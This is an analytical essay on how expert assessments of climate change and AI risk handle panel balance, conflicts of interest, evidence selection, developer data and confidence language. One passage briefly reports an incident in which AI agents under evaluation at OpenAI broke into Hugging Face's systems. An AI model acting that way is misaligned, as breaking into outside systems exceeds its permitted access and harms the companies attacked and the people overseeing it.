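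The department released the group's report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, on 29 July 2025. The report argued that climate models tend to overstate warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that warming from carbon dioxide may do less economic damage than people commonly believe. The same day, the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for American limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, and cited the group's work in support.

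Wright wrote in the foreword that he had exerted no control over the conclusions. That may be true, but independence from the sponsor is not enough, because an official who knows what five people have argued for years has little need to edit their text. The authors said they had concentrated on topics that recent assessments had played down or left out. That is a legitimate aim for a critique, which can expose weaknesses that a consensus body has stopped examining. The problem was that a government agency then used a selective critique as if it were a review of all the evidence.

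By the close of the public comment period on 2 September, more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, had published over 400 pages reviewing the report. They concluded that it was biased, full of errors and unfit to inform policy. Some complained that it misused their research. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather said that the report used a chart from his 2019 paper to argue that past projections of carbon dioxide were too high, but left out the paper's main finding, that older models had predicted the warming rather well.

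These reviewers were volunteers who had come together to rebut the report, so they were not a balanced panel. A study by the National Academies was more independent. The Academies paid for it from their own funds, and on 17 September their committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, had stood the test of time and now had even stronger evidence behind it.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had meanwhile sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 12 August. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group of outsiders for advice. The Act requires public notice, open meetings and public records. It also requires the membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions.

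Wright dissolved the group in early September, but the department did not withdraw the report at that point. The government argued that nothing was left for the court to decide. Judge William Young disagreed, and on 30 January 2026 he ruled that the department had violated the Act.

The EPA completed its repeal of the endangerment finding in February 2026. It based the final decision on its reading of the Clean Air Act and said it had not relied on the group's report. The plaintiffs won their case about how the department had obtained its advice, but the policy that the advice had supported still went ahead.

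### Fair balance when most experts agree

The Act doesn't say how a court should measure balance, and judges have struggled to do so. In 1983 a federal appeals court considered a committee of business executives whom President Reagan had asked to find savings in government. Anti-poverty groups wanted a seat, but the court let the committee stand because its task was to apply private-sector management methods, which executives were suited to do. In 1989 consumer advocates challenged a food safety committee, and the three judges disagreed. One found the committee balanced enough, one thought courts had no standard for deciding such questions, and one sided with the advocates. In 2020 the appeals court that covers Massachusetts held that judges can review claims about balance.

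Under these cases, whether a committee is balanced depends on its function. The Climate Working Group's function was to review evidence on the effects of greenhouse gases, so a membership drawn almost wholly from one side of that debate fails the balance requirement on any plausible reading. It is less clear what membership would have been lawful.

Proportional representation of views doesn't work on a small panel. Suppose 95% of the specialists on a question hold one view and 5% hold another. On a panel of five, the minority's share would be a quarter of a seat. Selectors must give it either no seats or one, which is a fifth of the panel and four times its share. The percentages also depend on who counts as a specialist, and a selector who wants a particular result can adjust that definition.

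An equal split would be worse because it would create false balance, and the law's reference to points of view doesn't require one. The law is better read as requiring that a panel reviewing evidence have members competent to judge every serious argument on the question, including the minority's, and that no selector screen out people for holding the prevailing view. Dissenters who get no seat should still be able to submit evidence and comment on drafts. How much space the text gives their position is a separate decision about the evidence.

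A weakness of this reading is that the majority decides which arguments are serious, and majorities in science have sometimes been wrong. That is a good argument for publishing the reasons for each appointment and for including some people from neighbouring fields, such as statistics, who have no stake in the dispute, but it does not justify a panel made up only of dissenters.

The distribution of expert opinion is often less clear on AI than on climate science. Bengio told reporters in September 2026 that experts still disagree about what one can plausibly extrapolate from the evidence on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. In a field this divided, a few appointments can shift a panel's conclusion, so the choice of members needs more explanation than when nearly everyone agrees.

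### When the experts work for the industry

The EMA can exclude drug company employees because hospitals and universities have plenty of people who understand medicines. Organisers of AI assessments have fewer independent experts to choose from. Neil Thompson of MIT and two co-authors reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of people with new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies had also built nearly all of the largest models by 2021, and they keep private much of what they know about how these systems behave during training. Many academics depend on industry for grants, computing power or jobs for their students. Oweke argues that industry funding skews AI research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society.

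An assessment without any company experts might therefore get basic facts about the newest systems wrong. But if it includes them, some of its authors will have salaries, and often shares, that depend on how governments respond to the report.

Oweke notes that four of the UN AI panel's 40 members hold their main posts at large US technology companies. According to the UN's list, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who directs research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Several other members founded or run smaller firms. The list includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

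At a press conference in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres described the panel's members as "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to the UN's transcript. The formal basis for this is that they serve in a personal capacity, so their employers may not instruct them. But a Meta director serving in that capacity still draws a salary from Meta. The panel's work does not replace that income because members are unpaid, according to an unnamed UN official quoted by Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings.

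None of this proves that employers influence what members say, and people with very different interests can hold the same opinion. At an event on 21 September, Barral was asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone, and replied that "investing in fear" was not very helpful. That remark might seem to reflect Google's interests, but The Straits Times also quotes Maria Ressa, a journalist with no such employer, who criticised talk of killer robots at the same event. Bengio, who has long warned of catastrophic risks, also objected to "shouting very loudly". Guessing at motives is therefore a poor substitute for rules.

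On the same day, the panel published its first thematic brief, which assessed an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls the authors "40 independent experts from all regions". But Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders, so an employee of Google or Meta could gain from harsh findings and an employee of Microsoft could lose from them. Conflicts of interest therefore depend on the subject of each text, and a single declaration on appointment doesn't settle who should work on what.

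The brief does not obviously spare the company criticism. The UN's release says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, although it treats the agents' own goals as the more serious concern. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that this emphasis shifts blame from the developers to the model and sidelines corporate liability. Even if they are right, company members may not have caused the emphasis, because many academics, including Bengio, also worry about loss of control. A public record of who drafted the brief and who recused themselves would let readers examine whether company members influenced it.

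### Donors, and the dispute over disclosure

The panel's own funding raises similar questions. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources. In February a journalist asked how an organisation short of cash would manage that, and Guterres said he was sure there would be many possibilities of finding funding. By July the panel's donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a body which warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

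In their July article, they call for itemised declarations of interests for each panel member, disclosure of the amount and conditions of every donation, and a standing committee with rules on recusal. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular output, and a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat. The secretariat is part of a UN office with its own policy mandate. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

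Tucker and colleagues disclose their own interests, as they ask the panel to do, so readers can take them into account. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel, and the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation fund their laboratory. Their proposal is moderate compared with the rules of other bodies. It would bring the panel close to the EMA on publication, but without the EMA's ban on company employees.

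The dispute intensified four days after the brief on OpenAI, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British newspaper *Byline Times*, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to someone who funded a company is more remote than a job there, but it can still matter, for example if a philanthropist owns shares in an AI developer and also pays for a panel member's research institute. Whether it matters depends on the amounts, the dates and the member's role.

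According to the newspaper's headline, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This could mean that a member broke a rule, or only that members declared interests and the UN is managing them. No such acknowledgement by the UN itself appears to be public, nor does any change to the panel's rules since the article. The UN's published position is still that mandatory disclosure helps keep members' advice impartial. On 6 October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their main objections.

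The panel could adopt a version of IARC's arrangement without losing its company experts. Barral or Nickel could explain how developers train and test a model, and could correct technical errors in a draft. Members without a stake in the companies concerned would write the judgement on how dangerous the model is. The panel would lose some expertise in making that judgement, where it matters most, and academics with industry grants would need the same scrutiny as employees. On a subject such as child safety or languages, fewer members would have to recuse themselves. To apply this rule, the panel would need a current list of each member's interests. Members already have to declare these to the UN, so the panel could start by publishing the declarations.

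## Finding and sifting the evidence

An author's interests and opinions can affect an assessment before she writes any of it, because she first has to decide which studies to read. Some bodies let authors choose studies using their knowledge of the field. The alternative is a systematic review, in which a team sets its question, search and selection rules in advance and reports them so that others can repeat the work.

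### Relying on what the experts know

Most IPCC chapters depend on the authors' own knowledge. Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2011), lead authors work from the peer-reviewed literature, material that other experts send them, and selected reports from outside the journals. They must identify differing views that have significant scientific support, but the rules don't prescribe a search. The IPCC (2010) said in a statement on its methods that chapter teams for the fourth assessment met four times, debated the quality of the literature and "used their expert judgment to agree conclusions".

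Having specialists choose studies from memory has advantages. They know which famous results nobody has been able to repeat, and they can cover hundreds of small questions in one chapter. But they more readily remember papers by colleagues and papers they agree with. Readers of the finished chapter also can't tell whether the team rejected a missing study or never found it.

### The steps of a systematic review

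Medical researchers developed most of the method of systematic review to find out which treatments work. A review starts with a narrow question that specifies the people or systems being studied, the comparison and the outcome. This stops the team from drifting towards an easier question that has more research. But one chapter of an assessment may contain dozens of such questions, each needing its own review.

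The review team then writes a protocol, which lists the databases, search terms, criteria for keeping a study and planned analysis. Ideally they publish it before they search, so that they can't quietly change the criteria after seeing which studies support which answer. Writing a protocol takes weeks, and in a field like AI the systems the review covers may be out of date by the time it appears.

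The search covers several databases, preprint servers, the websites of relevant organisations and the reference lists of papers already found. This makes the assessment less dependent on which papers its authors remember. It also reduces, in part, the effect of publication bias, the tendency of striking or favourable results to be published more often than others. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have positive results, while the regulator judged 51% of all the trials positive. A wide search can recover some of the missing results, but it also returns many irrelevant records.

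Two people usually screen those records separately, applying the criteria first to titles and abstracts and then to full texts, and they record the reason for each full text they exclude. Working separately exposes careless or slanted decisions, but it means doing the most tedious part of the job twice.

During appraisal, reviewers check each remaining study against a fixed list of possible faults, such as a poor comparison group, missing data or outcomes that the researchers measured but did not report. Without this check, a weak study might count as much as a strong one. Reviewers need to understand the methods, and even those who do often disagree when they use the same checklist.

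The last step is synthesis. If the studies measured similar things, the team can combine their results statistically. If not, they compare the results in a structured text. Either way, they have to account for every study they kept, including the inconvenient ones. Averaging very different studies, however, can give a precise answer that applies to none of them. The certainty of the finding is rated afterwards.

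Finding and sifting evidence is slow. Rohit Borah and colleagues reported in 2017 that 195 medical reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication and had about five authors each. On average, the reviewers kept about 3% of the studies they found. By comparison, the UN AI panel had three months to produce its whole preliminary report.

Berrang‐Ford, Döbbe and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence synthesis for accelerated learning on climate solutions*, conclude that IPCC authors have no time to review the primary research systematically. They want other researchers to write systematic reviews, which IPCC authors would then assess. Climate modellers already do something similar when many groups run the same experiments under a common protocol and compare the results. Reviews of which climate policies have worked are much rarer. Berrang‐Ford and colleagues attribute this partly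 to social scientists who consider the method too rigid for qualitative research. The same division of labour would suit AI. An assessment team could commission a few reviews on its most disputed questions and rely on expert knowledge for the rest.

### An invented search, and ten papers that count as one

Suppose a team wants to know whether phishing emails (messages meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money) deceive more recipients when a language model writes them than when a person does. The numbers in this example are invented.

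| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Records found | – | 2,400 |
| Duplicate records | 600 | 1,800 |
| Titles and abstracts that don't fit the question | 1,680 | 120 |
| Full texts that fail the criteria | 94 | 26 |
| Earlier versions of papers already kept | 4 | 22 |

Of the 94 rejected full texts, 41 had no emails by human writers for comparison, 33 measured how convincing the emails looked instead of whether anyone fell for them, and 20 contained no data. At one minute per abstract and 20 minutes per full text, two screeners would need a combined 140 hours before they began appraising the studies.

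Fifteen of the 22 papers find that AI emails deceive more people, but ten of those 15 analyse the same dataset, released by a company that sells email filters. The other 12 papers each collected their own data, and only five of them found the effect. The effect therefore appears in six of the 13 datasets.

If the company's customers are unusually careless, or its software wrongly labels some human emails as AI-written, all ten papers share the error. The effective number of independent findings from n equally precise papers is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two papers' errors. Ten papers count as ten findings if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2, if the correlation is 0.8. Ninety more papers on the same data would raise this only to about 1.25.

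Reusing data is still worthwhile because it tests the analysis. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Ten papers that agree are therefore good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one team's method, but they can't show that the company collected its data properly. Assessors will rarely know the correlation, but they can list the dataset behind each paper and count the datasets.

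### More papers than anyone can read

Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020), in *A Topography of Climate Change Research*, counted the papers on climate change in the Web of Science, a large database of journals. They found about 8,500 from 1990 to 1994 and 134,000 from 2007 to 2013. Another 202,000, or about 110 a day, appeared in the five years to 2018, almost as many as in the previous three decades together.

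IPCC authors could not keep up with the literature, and the number of studies they cited, as a proportion of the studies in the database, fell from 60% to 20%, according to an earlier analysis that Callaghan and colleagues cite. That analysis, *Learning about climate change solutions in the IPCC and beyond* (Minx, Callaghan and colleagues, 2017), concluded that comprehensive and transparent assessments were increasingly impossible without new tools and practices. They called for computer analysis of the literature, systematic reviews in the IPCC's procedures, and a stronger habit of synthesis in the social sciences.

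Many papers add little to earlier ones, and a report can cover every subject in its scope while citing a fifth of the literature, so the falling percentage doesn't prove that the IPCC's reports got worse. But the report's quality then depends heavily on how its authors choose that fifth, and expert choice leaves no record of how they chose.

Callaghan and his co-authors used machine learning to study which research the IPCC cites. Their program searched 378,000 abstracts for words that tend to occur together, grouped those words into 140 topics without human guidance, and scored each paper on every topic. The researchers drew a map that placed papers with similar scores close together. They also matched the papers with the IPCC's references, so they could compare a subject's share of the citations with its share of the literature.

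The IPCC's fifth assessment cited the social sciences 1.32 times as often as their share of the literature would suggest, although critics had often accused the IPCC of neglecting them. It underrepresented engineering and agricultural science. Biochar, a charcoal that can store carbon in soil, was 3.6 times as prominent in the literature as in the IPCC's citations.

The comparison is limited because the database omits some small journals, some books and most reports from outside the journals, and the search missed relevant studies that don't mention climate change. Callaghan and colleagues also say that citing every field in proportion would not be ideal, since experts can judge relevance better than an algorithm. The map is most useful as a list of subjects that an assessment's authors may have overlooked.

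In 2021 a team led by Max Callaghan trained a language model on abstracts that people had already sorted, then used it to pick out roughly 100,000 studies of the observed effects of climate change. Doing this by hand would have taken years.

Software can also do part of the screening in a systematic review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that this may have cut the workload by about 60% in some research settings. If the phishing team skipped 60% of its 1,800 abstracts, the two screeners would save 36 hours. To check the 1,080 skipped records, they could read 300 of them at random. Even if none of the 300 belonged in the review, they could be 95% confident only that the software had missed fewer than ten papers, and missing nine would be serious when they kept 26 full texts. The software is most likely to miss papers with unusual vocabulary, which the authors are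 also least likely to know about already.

### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

A team that finds the right literature can still go wrong by failing to read a source. In 2007, the volume on impacts in the IPCC's fourth assessment stated that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this, stating that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. The volume cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF.

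Yale Climate Connections (2010) traced the IPCC passage to an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*. Much of the wording is identical, and so is a mistake in an accompanying table. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year. Both the magazine and the IPCC gave the rate as 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21 instead of 121. The WWF report had the correct figure, so the IPCC can't have taken the table from it.

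The area figures come from a 1996 paper by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov. He was writing about all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350, which appeared in the magazine as 2035.

The origin of the claim about disappearance is less clear. *Down to Earth* attributed it to a report by the glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain, but the report doesn't contain it. *New Scientist* also published the 2035 date in 1999, after interviewing Hasnain, and the WWF report relied on that article. Hasnain denied giving the date, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?*, but according to a *New Scientist* account quoted by Skeptical Science, he called his comment "speculative". In MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010), Field, speaking for the IPCC, confirmed *New Scientist* as a source but not the paper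 with the date of 2350. The copied division error is still strong evidence that someone on the IPCC team used *Down to Earth*.

Reviewers had noticed problems in the second draft of the section, which drew 12 comments from experts and four from governments. David Saltz wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors acknowledged the point but left the text unchanged. Hayley Fowler pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors replied that they could not obtain the papers she recommended, although other IPCC authors cited at least one. When another reviewer complained that the section had only one reference, the authors added two, including the WWF report. Yale Climate Connections speculates that someone found text without a source and attached the nearest plausible one.

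In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) called the estimates "poorly substantiated" and regretted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. Those standards already required authors to review the quality and validity of each source.

Many commentators blamed grey literature, meaning reports and data from companies, governments and other organisations that no journal has peer-reviewed. Banning it would have excluded evidence that rarely appears in journals, such as energy statistics and government reports. Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk counted the 14,000 references in the IPCC's third assessment, published in 2001. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of them in the volume on physical science, 59% in the one on impacts and 36% in the one on reducing emissions. The InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies that reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010,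 concluded that grey literature belonged in the assessments. Scientific American reported that the chair of the council's review committee, Harold Shapiro, asked for clearer guidelines, stricter enforcement and flags to mark unreviewed sources.

Under rules the IPCC revised in 2011, authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may not use blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications as sources, and newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. If a source isn't publicly or commercially available, authors must supply a copy, which reviewers can request. But the rules don't require the flags that Shapiro wanted, and all sources go into one reference list.

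The new rules would have kept out *Down to Earth* and *New Scientist*, but not the WWF report the authors cited, because reports by organisations are still allowed. The WWF report doesn't contain the figure of 500,000 square kilometres, so anyone who had opened it to check would have caught the mistake, even under the old rules.

### Preprints and companies' own data

Scientists assessing AI risk can't rely on journals as much as the IPCC does. AI researchers usually post their papers online as preprints, before peer review, and a model may be obsolete by the time a journal accepts a study of it. For this reason, the UK government's principles for the AI Safety Report allow unreviewed sources and let the writers judge case by case which ones are good enough.

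Peer review is a weaker filter than its reputation suggests. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, and the organisers estimated that repeating the review would have changed about half of the conference's accepted papers. Preprints often hold up under review. Liam Brierley and colleagues compared life-science preprints from early 2020 with their later journal versions. The conclusions in the abstract stayed essentially the same in 83% of papers on Covid-19 and 93% of the others. The sample excluded preprints that no journal accepted, so the record for all preprints is probably worse.

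Whether outsiders can check a study matters more than whether it has passed peer review. A university preprint with public code and data is easier to check than a journal article about a company's private model. For AI assessments, a lack of peer review is therefore a less serious problem than developer-produced evidence, meaning test results or other findings about a system from the company that built it.

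The January 2025 edition of the AI Safety Report put an asterisk beside references that came from AI companies, including preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. The asterisk is simple and useful, and close to what Shapiro wanted from the IPCC, but it doesn't identify academic papers that depend on a company's data, like the ten in the phishing example. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues again used forecasts and company statements that were not published in journals. A count of the references by type, like Bjurström and Polk's for the IPCC, would show readers how much of each chapter relies on such material.

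Tucker and colleagues object that the UN AI panel relies heavily on developers' evidence after warning about self-assessment. Their examples are benchmark scores and a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The second example is less convincing, because the best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that doesn't sell AI models and that designs and runs its own tests. METR depends on developers for access to unreleased systems, but it is still much more independent than a company testing its own product. Tucker and colleagues also don't count the panel's sources, so "heavily" is their impression. Their main point still holds, because a panel that warns about developers' evidence and then uses it should explain how it allowed for the source. Tucker and colleagues don't propose a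 method for doing so either.

### Correcting for where evidence comes from

For each important finding, assessors could begin by recording who built the system, who designed and ran the test, who paid for it, who decided to publish the result, and whether an outsider could repeat the test. The rules on conflicts of interest separately cover an author's ties to the company.

Assessors next need to establish what the source stood to gain. In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. No comparable figure is established for AI, and even the direction of the bias can be unclear. A company gains from a high score on a coding test and from a good result on a safety test. Reporting that its model might help someone build a weapon may invite regulation, but it also advertises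 how powerful the model is. Discounting all evidence from developers by a fixed amount would therefore be arbitrary.

Assessors should also ask about results they haven't seen. Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests, its model passes five, and the company publishes only those five. Each published result may be accurate, but the record omits the 15 failures. Assessors can ask the company for a list of all the tests it ran and tell readers if it refuses. Results from a government institute or university team with access to the same model deserve more weight, as long as that group chose the tests itself.

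Finally, the team can work out its conclusion again without the company's evidence. In the phishing example, leaving out the filter company changes the count by dataset from six out of 13 to five out of 12, so the conclusion barely changes. If the team counted papers instead, the share would fall from 68% to 42%, showing that the apparent majority came from one company. If a finding disappears without the developer's evidence, the team should say that it depends on that evidence. Doing this for every sentence in a report would be impossible, but the UN panel's preliminary report has eight main findings, and a check of those would fit in a short appendix.

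## Stating how certain each finding is

After assessing the evidence for a finding, a team has to tell readers how far they can rely on it. Ordinary hedges do this badly, because one author may write "probably" for a chance of 55% and another for a chance of 90%, and readers can't tell the difference. The IPCC therefore gives its authors a fixed vocabulary. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version they used for the fifth and sixth assessments.

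### Evidence, agreement and confidence

The vocabulary has separate terms for confidence, meaning how well founded a finding is, and likelihood, meaning the probability of an outcome. A fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, and anyone who has examined the die can say so with very high confidence. Someone who estimates a one in six chance of rain from a single cloud is stating the same likelihood, but the estimate deserves very little confidence.

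Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way. Ten papers on one company's dataset would not count as independent lines. Authors then rate the agreement as low, medium or high.

Authors use these two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement should go with higher confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams may give different levels to the same pair of ratings. Authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only on subjects of major concern, and should explain why they are presenting them.

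Some findings get no confidence level at all:

| Evidence and agreement | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a probability |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | A confidence level or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | The two ratings only |

These rules cover six of the nine possible combinations. They leave out medium evidence with medium agreement, which AI assessors would probably encounter often. Mastrandrea and colleagues also don't say whose agreement they mean. If it is agreement between studies, assessors count it twice, because consistency is already part of the evidence rating. If it is agreement between experts, the rating depends on which experts the team has in mind.

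### When authors may use a likelihood term

Each likelihood term stands for a range of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
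| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and authors should choose the most informative wording. "About as likely as not" is a claim about probability, so authors must not use it to mean that nobody knows. Under the guidance, a narrower range or a full probability distribution is preferable to any of these terms when authors can give one.

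If authors barely understand the processes behind a quantity, they report only evidence and agreement. If they know its direction, or its size to within a factor of ten, they add a confidence level where they can. Once they can give a range, they may attach a probability to it. When they state the probability of an event or a full probability distribution, they should have high or very high confidence in it, but they don't have to state the confidence level. Readers who know this rule can infer from "very likely" alone that the authors have at least high confidence in the estimate.

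When one finding depends on another, authors should rate the cause and the effect separately. For example, they can be sure that a given amount of warming would damage a crop without being sure that the warming will happen. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact, without qualifiers.

The chapter should include a traceable account for each key finding, describing the evidence, the degree of agreement and how the authors weighed them. The account may include the standards of evidence they applied, the assumptions they made and how they reconciled conflicting lines of research. A critic can then object to a particular step instead of the whole conclusion. The account can't prove that the team reasoned this way, because authors can write a justification after settling on an answer.

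Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a rating before discussion begins. This takes a few minutes, and a team that kept the ratings could later show how far its members had disagreed.

### How medicine and cancer research do it

Many medical guideline groups use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that an international working group has developed since 2000. GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means that reviewers are very confident that the true effect of a treatment is close to the estimate. Reviewers rate certainty separately for each outcome, because the same trials may provide strong evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure but little evidence about whether it prevents deaths.

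Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high certainty, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have faults, their results conflict, their estimates are imprecise, or there are signs of publication bias. They also lower it for indirectness, which means that the studies examined different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

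With GRADE, readers can see why a rating is low, whereas they need the traceable account to understand an IPCC confidence level. But each step in GRADE is still a judgement, and its starting points suit treatments better than technologies, because nobody can randomly assign countries to have advanced AI or not. Most findings about AI's effects on society would therefore start at low. Indirectness is still a useful category for AI, because tests on short, tidy tasks are often used as a proxy for performance at work.

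The cancer agency IARC rates the strength of the evidence that an agent is a hazard, meaning that it can cause cancer at all. Its working groups weigh studies of people, animals and biological mechanisms, then place the agent in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 2A (probably carcinogenic), 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or 3 (not classifiable). They do not estimate the risk, which is the probability that someone exposed to a certain amount will get cancer. "Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning in these categories.

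In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in Group 1, along with tobacco smoke, because there was strong evidence that it can cause cancer. The group is based on the strength of that evidence, not on the size of the risk. Estimates cited by the World Health Organization at the time attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco. Many newspaper readers understandably took the shared group to mean that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes.

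IARC has good reasons to classify only hazard. Risk also depends on how much of a substance people eat, breathe or touch, which varies between countries and over time, often without anyone measuring it. A finding about hazard holds everywhere, and national regulators can combine it with local data on exposure. But people have to make decisions about risk, and for that they need exposure data that the classification doesn't include.

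The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. A single confidence level for "AI increases biological risk" would hide this difference in certainty, so authors should rate the capability and the expected harm separately.

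### What readers make of the words

A fixed scale helps only if readers understand its terms roughly as the authors do. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range in the sentence itself. The estimates deviated significantly from the official meanings, even among people who had the table, but were closer among those who saw the numbers in the sentence.

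Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2014 with a much larger sample of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group read sentences containing the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" and could consult the table. The other group read the same sentences with the numerical range beside each term. People who read the words alone gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Those who saw the ranges gave estimates closer to the IPCC's and distinguished better between the terms. Their interpretations also varied less between languages, which matters for reports that governments read in translation.

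The studies tested whether members of the public understood the intended probability, not whether they made better decisions. Ministry officials who use the reports every day may understand the terms better. But the pattern appeared in every country studied, and printing "very likely (90–100%)" adds only a few characters. The IPCC's sixth assessment still explained the terms in footnotes.

Confidence terms are harder to clarify because there are no numbers to print with them. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors and readers should not interpret these terms as probabilities, but someone who sees "high confidence" may well think of 80% or 90%. Mastrandrea and colleagues also note that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently when the consequences seem severe. A "10% chance of dying" sounds worse than a "90% chance of surviving", so they advise authors to consider giving both.

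### Authors don't use the scales consistently either

The three volumes of the fourth assessment, published in 2007, had no common measure of certainty. The volume on physical science mostly used likelihood terms. The volume on impacts mainly used a numerical confidence scale, on which high confidence meant about eight chances in ten. The volume on reducing emissions described only evidence and agreement.

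The sentence about the Himalayan glaciers mixed two scales by calling a likelihood "very high", a term used only on the confidence scale.

In its 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council found that some authors had assigned high confidence to statements with little evidence behind them. Others had made statements so vague that almost nothing could refute them. For example, "Climate change will affect some farmers" deserves very high confidence but is useless. The 2010 guidance was partly a response to this review, and under it findings should not be "so general that they lose substantive meaning". The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) lists the guidance's goals as distinguishing the measures more clearly and using them consistently across the three working groups.

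In 2020 Scott Janzwood analysed the IPCC's special reports on 1.5 °C, land, and the oceans and ice, and interviewed lead authors of the last two. He found that the reports continued an earlier shift towards confidence terms, and that authors were still unsure how the scales related to each other. This may matter little within one chapter, where the same people make all the ratings, but it matters when readers compare chapters and assume that "medium confidence" means the same in both.

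### The AI assessments hedge in ordinary language

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not define a scale for confidence or likelihood in its summary, its findings or its chapter on evidence gaps. Bengio and colleagues do not define one in the opening pages or introduction of the 2026 AI Safety Report. Both groups express how certain they are in everyday words. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". The UN panel writes that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that "science cannot yet say with confidence" whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy.

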